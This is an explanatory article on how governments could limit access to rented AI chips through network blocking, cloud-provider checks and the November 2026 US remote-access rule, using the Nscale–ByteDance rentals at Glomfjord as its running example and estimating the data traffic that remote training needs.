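# Enforcing limits on AI computing power through internet infrastructure

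## How rented computing power is reached over the internet

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling access to the chips it runs on. Its best-known tool is the export control, which forbids companies to ship the most powerful chips to certain countries or customers. Chips suit this kind of control because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. But a company can also rent time on chips in another country and use them over the internet, so a government that wants to limit who uses them must deal with the connection as well as the shipments. It might order internet service providers (ISPs) to block the traffic, order network operators to cut off a data center, require chips that stop working when they lose their network connection, or, in the most extreme case, shut down whole networks. How well these measures could work depends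 on what the connection consists of and who runs each part of it.

Nscale, headquartered in the United Kingdom, is a cloud provider, a company that operates chips and rents out their use. Its data center at Glomfjord in Norway houses 2,304 Nvidia B200s, AI chips that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, cannot import into China. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rents them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Spring accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, and the Financial Times, which reported the deal, described it as legal. Dina (2026) points out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that Nscale's filing for its stock-market listing does not name ByteDance, though a loan agreement among the supporting documents names Spring.

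Other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements. Tencent rents Nvidia chips in Japan and Australia from the Japanese operator Datasection in a deal worth more than $1.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* reports that Nscale has also agreed to lease Tencent about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at an Indonesian site due for completion in early 2027. That account also relies on the Financial Times, and Reuters said in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* that it could not immediately verify the report.

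The industry calls rented computing power infrastructure as a service. Lawyers use the term remote access for using chips from another location. Export law developed around goods that cross a border, but rented chips stay where they are. The US Commerce Department had advised that a provider of computing capacity does not ship any commodity, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So in the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule of November 2026 then brought large rentals of this kind under a licence requirement.

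### From the keyboard to the cluster

Suppose an engineer at Spring's office in Singapore wants to start a job on the Norwegian chips. The request would ordinarily take the following route, though Spring's real set-up may differ in places.

Every device on the internet has a numeric Internet Protocol (IP) address, and data travel between addresses in packets, small units that each carry the sender's and destination's addresses. People remember names better than numbers, so the engineer types a name and her computer looks up the number in the Domain Name System (DNS). Her computer sends the query to a server called a resolver, which may be run by her employer, her ISP or an independent company. The resolver's operator learns which name she looked up and the address she asked from. If the resolver hasn't stored the answer, it queries the registry operator responsible for the ending of the name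 (for .com, the American company Verisign) and then the server that holds the cloud provider's own records.

A resolver's operator can withhold the answer from its own users, and a registry operator can disable the name for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* (2026), a report by Ling Zhu for the US Congress, attributes this power to the registry operators, not to ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that coordinates the system. In March 2022 ICANN refused a Ukrainian government request to disconnect domains associated with Russia, saying that it does not control internet access or content. None of these steps affects the machine in Norway, which keeps its numeric address, and users can get that address without a lookup.

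The engineer's packets leave the office through an access provider, the ISP that connects homes, offices and other end users. Because the provider supplies the office's connection, it can usually match the office's IP address to a paying subscriber, which networks further along the route cannot do. It can also see where packets go, when, and how many. It can end the subscription or discard only the packets bound for chosen destinations.

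The access provider ordinarily cannot read the packets it carries, because the two ends of the connection encrypt the contents, scrambling them with keys that only those ends hold. Cloud services often use a protocol called Transport Layer Security for this. The addresses on the outside of each packet stay readable because the network needs them to deliver it. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the real addresses too. The engineer's computer encrypts each packet whole and sends it to an intermediary, which decrypts it and forwards it under an address of its own. The access provider then sees only traffic to the intermediary, and the cloud provider sees only traffic from it. Companies use VPNs every day so that staff can reach internal systems from home, so observers can infer little about what a user is doing from the presence of a VPN.

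The packets cross several separately owned networks between Singapore and Norway. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, with no central point directing traffic between them. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, which is how a router in Singapore gets a route to Glomfjord. Some neighbours exchange traffic directly, without paying a third network to carry it, which is called peering. Others pay a backbone operator to carry their traffic over long distances, which is called transit.

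A backbone operator can drop packets for a given address, stop accepting a neighbour's announcements, or end the contract and switch off the link. It sees the addresses on passing packets and the volume of traffic between them, but its customer is the neighbouring network, and it has no record of the engineer. It may not see both directions of the traffic, because replies often take another route. If one operator drops the Norwegian addresses while others still announce a way to them, routers shift the traffic to a remaining path, usually within minutes. To isolate a well-connected site, a government would need action from either all the networks connected to it or the site's own operator.

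Large customers can skip much of this stretch. They can lease a private line, a circuit reserved for them, from their own premises to the cloud provider's. Amazon sells the cloud end of such connections as Direct Connect, and Microsoft as ExpressRoute. The largest cloud providers also own long-distance fibre, including undersea cables such as Google's Dunant, which runs between the United States and France. A customer's traffic can enter such a provider's network in the customer's own city and stay on it all the way to the chips, in which case the cloud provider is also the backbone operator. An order addressed only to access providers would not cover private lines.

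In Norway, the packets enter the cloud provider's own network, where the provider can watch for irregular behaviour and filter traffic with a firewall, which admits or rejects it according to set rules. The provider can also see the address the connection appears to come from and block connections from addresses that seem to belong to a particular country, which is called geo-blocking.

The user then logs in. The provider holds an account for the customer, with a contract, a name and a means of payment, and can suspend that account. It knows less about the person logging in. A password or digital key shows only that someone has the right credentials, and a customer that rents a whole cluster often keeps its own list of users and issues the keys itself. When an engineer logs in directly to a rented machine, the encrypted connection may end inside that machine, so the provider carries the traffic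 without reading it.

The provider can also be several companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that ByteDance intends to use. Aolani Cloud, which has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, would own and operate the cluster, and a separate company, Aivres, would supply the servers. Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, while the new cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, and it was not clear who was paying. A regulator who wanted the operator's records would first have to establish which of these companies keeps them.

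After logging in, the engineer submits a job, and a program called a scheduler assigns it to a set of chips. From then on, most of the communication stays inside the building, as the chips exchange intermediate results over the cluster's internal network. If the code and data are already on site, she can close her laptop and the job will keep running for days. The cluster's operator can end the job or cut the power. It can also count the chips in use, time them and measure the electricity they draw, even when it does not know what they are computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how operators could use their position to verify identity, classify workloads and account for the computing power each customer consumes.

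The bank Macquarie, which lent money for chip purchases, required Nscale to monitor Spring's use and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls.

### Four ways of cutting a user off

"Cutting off" a user of AI chips can mean any of four acts, which different companies carry out and which leave different things running afterwards.

A cloud provider can refuse a customer by declining or ending the contract, without any action by a network operator. Oracle reportedly cancelled an agreed five-year lease of about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. The Financial Times reported this, and Reuters repeated it in *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* but could not verify it. Other customers are unaffected by a refusal, and the provider can rent the chips to someone else. Refusal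 cannot stop a company that runs its own data center abroad, because that company does not rent from a provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests interpreting "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their own chips.

A network operator blocks chosen destinations by refusing to carry traffic to them while still carrying other traffic. The rental contract remains in force, the chips keep running, and the customer may still reach them through a network that does not apply the block.

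Disconnecting a data center cuts its links to the rest of the internet, so all its customers lose access, including lawful ones. A job that needs nothing from outside the site still runs to completion, and its results stay in the site's storage until someone restores a link or carries the disks out.

The computation ends only when the chips stop. The cluster's operator can stop them with a command, and anyone who controls the building's power supply can stop them without a network. A chip designer could also make the chips halt when disconnected by requiring a regular signal from outside. Without such a design, a government order for ISPs to block Glomfjord in the middle of a training run would not affect the run itself.

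### The Congressional Research Service's assessment

Zhu's report for the Congressional Research Service considers how far the United States could keep foreign users from accessing AI chips in American clouds, and finds a weakness at every level of the network. It describes the internet as a stack of layers. The application layer, at the top, is where users interact with websites and other services. The transport and network layers below it split messages into packets and route them by IP address. The link and physical layers, at the bottom, move the data from one device to the next over cable or radio.

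At the application layer, a cloud provider could ask each new customer for its name, principal place of business and means of payment. Zhu expects intermediaries to defeat this check, because Chinese AI developers have reportedly worked through brokers, subsidiaries and shell firms in other countries, and paid in cryptocurrency to hide their identities. Glomfjord is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Macquarie knew that Spring belonged to ByteDance, and Nscale had a third party investigate both companies. The deal was lawful and did not depend on hiding the customer's identity, so it doesn't show how well identity checks work when a customer has a legal reason to hide.

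Encryption can also hide what customers do with rented computing power. Zhu gives the example of "zero-knowledge" encryption, which lets customers store data in the cloud that only they can read. A provider that cannot read a customer's files will find it hard to tell whether the customer is doing anything malicious. This holds for storage, but chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before processing them, and keeping the data hidden from the operator during processing requires special hardware. Encryption also does not conceal how many chips a customer uses or for how long, so it interferes less with rules that limit the amount of computing power than with rules that restrict what it is used for.

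Blocking by IP address is no more effective, according to the report. Providers can map some addresses to a region, but only approximately and not always correctly. Users can also get round geo-blocking with VPNs or anonymising networks such as Tor, which relays traffic through a chain of computers.

The remaining option is for cloud providers to rely on ISPs to disconnect the backbone cables to a particular country. Zhu objects that this would cut off everyone in the country, not just those trying to reach American chips. Lawyers and engineers call such damage to lawful services overblocking.

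These judgements are tentative, and the report gives no measurements for them, but they can be tested. Records from website blocking, routing failures and national internet shutdowns show who lost access and who found another way in, and a remote user's traffic can be measured.

The assessment is also limited to chips in American clouds and to cutting off the countries where the users are. The Glomfjord chips are in Norway, and Spring's packets need never cross American soil, so an order to American ISPs might not affect them. Norway could have the site disconnected without cutting off Singapore or China. The report does not assess that measure or the option of stopping the chips themselves.

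## Rules on renting AI chips, and enforcement by the cloud provider

The United States has tried to limit rented computing through cloud providers and the companies that sell them chips, because a provider can refuse one customer and still serve the rest. Its main instrument is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau released it in mid-November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

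Older rules already covered purchases. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports the bureau's confirmation that this applies wherever outside the United States the chips are going. A supplier would therefore have needed a licence to sell ByteDance B200s for its own data center in Norway, but renting the chips avoided this requirement. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, welcomed the new rule as closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

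### Which rentals need a licence

The rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a covered company. Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip of the generation before the B200, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the H100's TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

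Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. It is 11,984,824 for 757 H100s and 12,000,656 for 758, so the licence requirement begins at 758 H100s, the same number National Law Review gives. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. By the same estimates, 334 B200s are enough, or 223 of the later B300s. The rentals reported in the news are far larger. Spring's 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold.

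Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at once, but not how long it can use it. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s and run them continuously for a year. The limit is still tighter than that of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that the bureau never enforced and has now repealed. That rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence.

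A provider cannot get below the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing power supplied from "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as sites whose connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A digital link between the sites is enough. The firm finds it unclear whether a provider must also add together what it supplies to separate restricted customers. If so, a provider with twenty small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of them has enough chips to train a large model. Otherwise, related companies could each rent a share, and the provider would have to discover the relationship itself.

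Covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia and Iran among these countries, along with much smaller economies such as Haiti and Nicaragua. A company's place of incorporation doesn't matter, so the rule covers Spring through its parent.

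According to the bureau's introduction to the rule, the words "to or for" widen the group to include a data center whose customer is itself unrestricted but trains AI models for a covered company, helps train them, or provides models to such a company. Read literally, the last condition could apply to a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells a Chinese firm access to its model. The data center's operator would then have to know about its customer's sale to a company the operator has never dealt with.

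The rule exempts companies that use the chips for "commercial recommender systems", provided the exporter reports the arrangement. These systems rank products or videos to choose which ones to show a user. Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such ranking and may not generate new content. The exemption matters for ByteDance because TikTok depends on a recommender system. It is also the hardest part of the rule for a provider to check, because it depends on what the customer computes, which the provider often cannot see.

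The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, and, as National Law Review points out, the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore rent 2,000 B200s in Virginia without a licence under § 744.24, but would need one to rent them in Norway. The rule does cover American companies' data centers abroad, since it has no exception for them.

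The bureau added a separate requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers chips in those countries especially likely to end up with prohibited users. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must report monthly. Nscale is British, so its planned Indonesian site for Tencent would seem to need approval under both requirements.

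### Knowledge, and chips already in place

A supplier needs the licence only if it knows of the restricted use, but "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable. Suppliers also cannot avoid the requirement by not asking, because the new rule makes them obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether people or companies in a covered country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale.

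This gives a data center a commercial reason to answer questions, since its supplier will otherwise hesitate to sell to it. But a data center can still give false answers, and if its papers are complete and plausible, the supplier can make the sale unless something else looks wrong.

Glomfjord's chips were already installed when the rule came out, so a condition on sales alone would not have covered them. The bureau covered such chips by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if no chip moves. An operator that lawfully bought chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold must therefore get a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must now warn recipients about this when they deliver chips without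 a licence.

Data centers that were already supplying covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence. A pending application is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The bureau reviews applications case by case. This part of the rule applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, which is not defined, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. Unless the recommender exemption applies, Nscale would have to obtain a licence for Spring by 17 February or risk "future export restrictions", in the rule's wording.

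### The dispute over authority

Lawyers disagree about whether the export powers Congress gave the Commerce Department in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 extend to rentals. The department had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department restrict remote use of AI chips through cloud services, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but had not become law when the bureau issued the rule. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change, and WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt that existing law supports the whole rule.

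The bill doesn't settle whether the bureau already has this power, because an agency can ask for clear authority while believing that it already has an arguable claim to it. The bureau's case is strongest for new sales, because export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods, and § 744.24 adds one more prohibited use. For installed chips that an operator later rents to a Chinese customer, the bureau has to argue that a new customer is a new use of the hardware.

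Existing rentals such as Spring's are the hardest to describe as transfers, because nothing about them changed in November 2026. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these 90-day licences would give relief from. In addition, the threatened consequence is a restriction on later exports, which the bureau can impose without treating the rental itself as an offence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The announcement says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

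The bureau now says that the 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that would be the main remote user. The test, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is whether the company uses "greater than 50 percent of total compute" at the data center. The bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

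The bureau's new reading could call past deals into question, including one by INF Tech, a Chinese AI company that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a data center in Indonesia. The deal was treated as lawful at the time. A similar one today would be at nearly seven times the threshold, in a country that has its own licence requirement. Under the new reading, whether the original deal was an offence would depend on whether INF Tech was to use more than half of the data center's computing power. The same test would apply to Glomfjord, where Spring appears to be the only user of the B200s.

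Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and the bureau's own conduct in 2025 supports the objection. That May, it issued a policy statement on supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the statement called this a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If every rental with a Chinese majority user had needed a licence since 2023, it would have been odd for the bureau to warn only about weapons and military intelligence. Moolenaar's word "loopholes" also fits better with the view that the rentals had been legal.

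### What a provider has to do

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between the regulator and AI developers, somewhat as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. Providers would secure the chips and the models on them, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules against violators. The November 2026 rule includes much of the record-keeping and verification, but it puts pressure on providers partly through their chip suppliers. In practice, a provider has to identify each customer and its owners, measure the customer's usage, and be ready to refuse or suspend service.

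It can be hard to identify the customer even when no one lies. Some data center operators rent out only space and power, and a tenant installs its own chips and rents them to others. The operator then has no account for the person using the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that foreign operators may be liable under US export law for restricted users who gain access through tenants or sub-tenants, because the controls apply to the hardware permanently. It advises operators to know who owns each chip on the premises, who uses it, and for what purpose.

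In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) separately proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing to check their customers, citing the use of American servers by malicious foreign hackers. The proposal concerned providers that the November 2026 rule does not cover when they rent out chips in the United States. It also had a different purpose. A hacker may need only one server for an afternoon, so checks against hacking have to cover small customers, whereas a limit of 758 H100s concerns relatively few large ones.

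Checking a large customer's ownership is usually harder than checking its identity, since nobody rents hundreds of chips without negotiations and a contract. The rule covers control as well as ownership, which the bureau says is meant to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A provider can find registered shareholders in many countries' company records, but it is much less likely to find a private agreement that lets a Chinese firm direct a Singaporean one. Aolani Cloud, for example, would take a supplier considerable work to check because of its Cayman Islands holding structure.

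The operator then has to measure use. At Glomfjord this is easy, because Spring rents a known set of chips. In a shared cloud, where customers rent chips by the hour, the provider would have to choose between counting the chips a customer has reserved and counting the most it uses at any one time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure use across their whole customer base. The firm also warns that existing rental contracts may not entitle the operator to the information it needs.

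VPNs already weaken geo-blocking, but even perfectly accurate geo-blocking would fit the rule badly because the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Spring's staff in Singapore would pass a location check, while a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai would fail it even though the rule does not restrict their employer. Location screening can do little more here than prompt a provider to look more closely at an account with a Chinese address.

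If the checks show that a customer is covered and there is no licence, the provider refuses service or suspends the account. Suspension is the strongest measure available to anyone outside the customer's company, short of cutting the power. The provider can end the running job and cut off the customer's access to the chips and its stored data, and it can restore service if it has made a mistake.

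### Refusals and hidden customers

Oracle's reported cancellation of its Tencent lease shows that pressure from officials can be enough to make a provider refuse a customer. However, Tencent was openly the customer, and Oracle is an American company with a lot to lose by defying US officials. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (24 November 2026) reported a case further from American territory. Malaysia was advising its data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed.

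The Malaysian case is evidence that data centers abroad may come under pressure to apply American decisions, but it is limited because advice is weaker than an order and the report doesn't include how many operators complied. A blacklist is also the easiest kind of rule to apply, since the operator only has to compare names. It doesn't help the operator detect a company using a new name or a broker renting chips for somebody else.

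Brokers and shell companies are the main difficulty for every check described here, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has some experience with them from chip shipments. Its list of warning signs includes a buyer whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips. These signs are suited to catching smuggling, in which the data center may not exist. In a hidden rental, only the user's identity is false. The data center is real, it has power and cooling, and the chips are where the papers say they are, so a supplier inspecting the site would find nothing wrong.

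Operators have a better chance of detecting evasion by watching how customers use the chips over time. An operator should ask questions if a supposed local start-up rents 2,000 chips, pays on time through a third company and never seems to have a product. Macquarie's reporting condition for Nscale relied on the same idea. But this works only if the operator wants to find out. Spring brought in most of Nscale's revenue, and a provider in that position would be reporting its main source of income. Banks face the same conflict with rich clients, and governments address it with fines and inspections. The November 2026 rule relies more on the supplier's questions and the threat of losing future chips.

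### For and against control through providers

The best argument for this kind of control is that it is precise. A provider can cut off one company without affecting a hospital or university that uses the same data center, which an export ban on a whole country cannot do. Katten notes that under the rule, data centers in allied countries can still buy American chips for unrestricted customers. Rental also lets a government restrict access later, because a provider can end a rental if the customer or the law changes, while a seller has little control over a chip once it is sold.

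Critics can reply that the rule makes companies do checks they are poorly equipped to do. A server supplier in Taiwan must judge how a data center in Norway checks its customers, and the data center must judge what those customers do for their own customers. Large providers have compliance departments, but small ones may refuse any customer with a Chinese connection to avoid the risk, including some that the rule allows to rent.

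A more serious objection is that customers might leave for providers that use no American technology. They would need different chips, not just servers made elsewhere, because the rule still applies when covered American chips are built into foreign-made products. As long as Nvidia's chips are clearly better or easier to obtain outside China, a restricted company loses something by leaving. If that advantage shrinks, the rule would mainly drive customers away from American suppliers.

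It is also unclear how strictly the United States will apply the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, but calls a middle path more likely. Case-by-case licensing allows either approach. An administration that wanted a trade agreement could grant licences for large rentals without changing the regulation.

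### Providers beyond the regulator's reach

The United States can pressure a foreign data center mostly by withholding what it still needs, such as new chips. An operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips every year or two therefore has a strong reason to obey. One that already has all the chips it wants can keep renting them to a Chinese company. The United States can put that operator on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, but the chips it already has will keep working.

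The bureau's answer is to pressure the host country. Under the rule, it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status for the country in the export system. Malaysia and Norway have good reasons to avoid these penalties, but Russia and Iran have less to lose because they are already under embargo. The threat will also do little about data centers inside China that run smuggled chips, or about operators abroad that use Chinese-designed ones. According to Mondaq, the bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might violate US export rules, but a company that has given up American suppliers has less reason to heed the warning.

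In these cases, a government that knows where an uncooperative data center is might ask the operators that carry its traffic to block or disconnect it. The operators would need no help from the data center, but the November 2026 rule depends on who owns the customer, which a network operator cannot tell from an address. Blocking every address at the site would avoid that problem but would also cut off all its other customers. To stop only the restricted company, the operator would have to identify that company's traffic, which may be too small to notice.

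## How much traffic remote computing needs

A remote user's traffic depends on how they use the chips. Uploading the training data for a large model can fill a fast connection for half a day. Training the model may then need no outside traffic, and one person reading the finished model's answers receives less data than a phone call uses. Cutting or slowing the connection would therefore stop some uses of a cluster and barely affect others.

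### Transfer times

Engineers measure files in bytes and connections in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so

transfer time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

The examples here are illustrative. They use round numbers and assume that the transfer runs at full speed with nothing else on the line.

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training set of 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each takes up 60 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes). At 8 bits per byte, sending it at 10 gigabits (billion bits) per second takes about 13 hours. A finished model is much smaller. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 1 TB at 1 byte per parameter. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or 22 hours at 100 megabits (million bits) per second.

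Text output needs even less. If a model produces 50 tokens a second for each of 1,000 users, at 4 bytes a token, it sends 1,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1.6 Mbit/s, not counting packet overhead. Models that produce images or video send far more.

| Illustrative transfer | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, 60 TB | 13 hours | 5.6 days | 56 days | 1.5 years |
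| Finished model, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Text for 1,000 users, 1.6 Mbit/s | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |

Real projects are of a similar size. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model that Marin, an open AI research project, is training on 18 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes a token, the data come to 72 TB, which would take 16 hours to transfer at 10 Gbit/s. The run takes about three months. It was under way by 2 September 2026, and Marin expects to finish this stage on 1 December. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters and over 30 trillion tokens according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, would need at least twice the times in the table.

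### What a bandwidth cap would slow

A bandwidth cap limits how much data a connection may carry each second. It is milder than a block and would mostly affect the first upload. A cap of 100 Mbit/s would stretch the 13-hour upload in the example to 56 days. But the data have to be uploaded only once, because they can stay on the cluster's disks for later models, and training can start before the upload finishes. Uploading Marin's 72 TB over 90 days would require about 74 Mbit/s, less than the cap.

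Keeping a finished model from leaving is harder. To hold a 1 TB model in for 30 days, a government would have to set the cap at about 3.1 Mbit/s. Home users typically upload at around 60 Mbit/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so the site would have about a twentieth of a household's upload speed. The developer might not need to move the model, since 3.1 Mbit/s is enough to send text to about 1,900 users at the rate assumed above. An engineer's typed commands and the progress figures she reads back need even less.

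A cap that low would make a data center nearly useless to its other customers. To spare them, someone would have to separate the target's traffic from everyone else's. The cloud provider is best placed to do this, but it could simply suspend that customer's account instead.

### Training in a disconnected cluster

During training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate small changes to the parameters and share them with one another before starting the next batch. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second. These links run inside the building, so a job with its code and data on site doesn't need the outside connection.

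OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models without internet access as a safety measure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its staff presumably still reach the clusters over internal links, so the buildings are not cut off in the way a government might cut them off, but the training itself evidently needs nothing from the live internet.

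How long a training run would last after being disconnected depends partly on whether anyone on site can fix it. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most of the interruptions came from faulty chips or memory. Large clusters save their progress often, keep spare servers and restart automatically, so a single fault doesn't necessarily end the run. Without a connection, though, a customer in another country can't see that the training has gone wrong or correct it. If everyone who knows how to fix the run works remotely, it may stop within days.

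Some jobs would stop sooner. A program that fetches its data from elsewhere would stop once it had used its stored data, and one that must check a password or software licence with an outside server may fail at the next check. A customer that expected a disconnection could set up its jobs to avoid these dependencies.

### Carrying data on disks

People can also carry data in and out of a disconnected site. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which their employer had rented at a Malaysian data center. They planned to build a model and take it home.

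Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a much larger amount, 80 TB on each drive and about 4,800 TB in all. This is probably a misreading of 80 TB as the size of each drive rather than the total. The largest magnetic hard drives then on sale held less than 40 TB, while 80 TB spread over 60 drives is about 1.3 TB each, an ordinary size. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

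If the journey took 24 hours from door to door, the suitcases moved data at an average of 7.4 Gbit/s. Sending 80 TB over a 100 Mbit/s connection would have taken 74 days. The return trip would be easier because a 1 TB model fits on one of those drives.

Shipping disks can't replace a connection for people using a model from abroad, because every question and answer would have to be shipped too. But once the developer has brought the model back to its own country, it can run the model on any suitable chips there, and answering questions takes far fewer chips than training. Disconnecting the data center would then be too late to stop the model from being used. A licence rule based on the number of chips, such as the US rule of November 2026, applies regardless of how the data travel.

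### Training across distant sites

Cutting a connection has a larger effect when the chips in one training run are spread across several sites, because the data they exchange, which normally stays inside one building, has to travel over outside links. Developers have a reason to try this, since it is hard to find enough electricity for the largest runs in one place. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build individual data centers of several gigawatts first.

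In the simplest arrangement, every site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their changes to keep the copies identical. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one set of changes is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 160 Gbit/s. If the sites exchange changes only every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, the average falls to 320 Mbit/s. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces that to 80 Mbit/s, which a good home or office connection can handle.

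These figures are illustrative too. They include only one outgoing copy of the changes, while a common way of combining changes moves about twice that amount over each site's link. They also exclude delays and packet overhead. They are based on the assumptions that each site spreads its sending evenly over the whole interval and that the model learns as well from rare, compressed exchanges as from frequent, exact ones.

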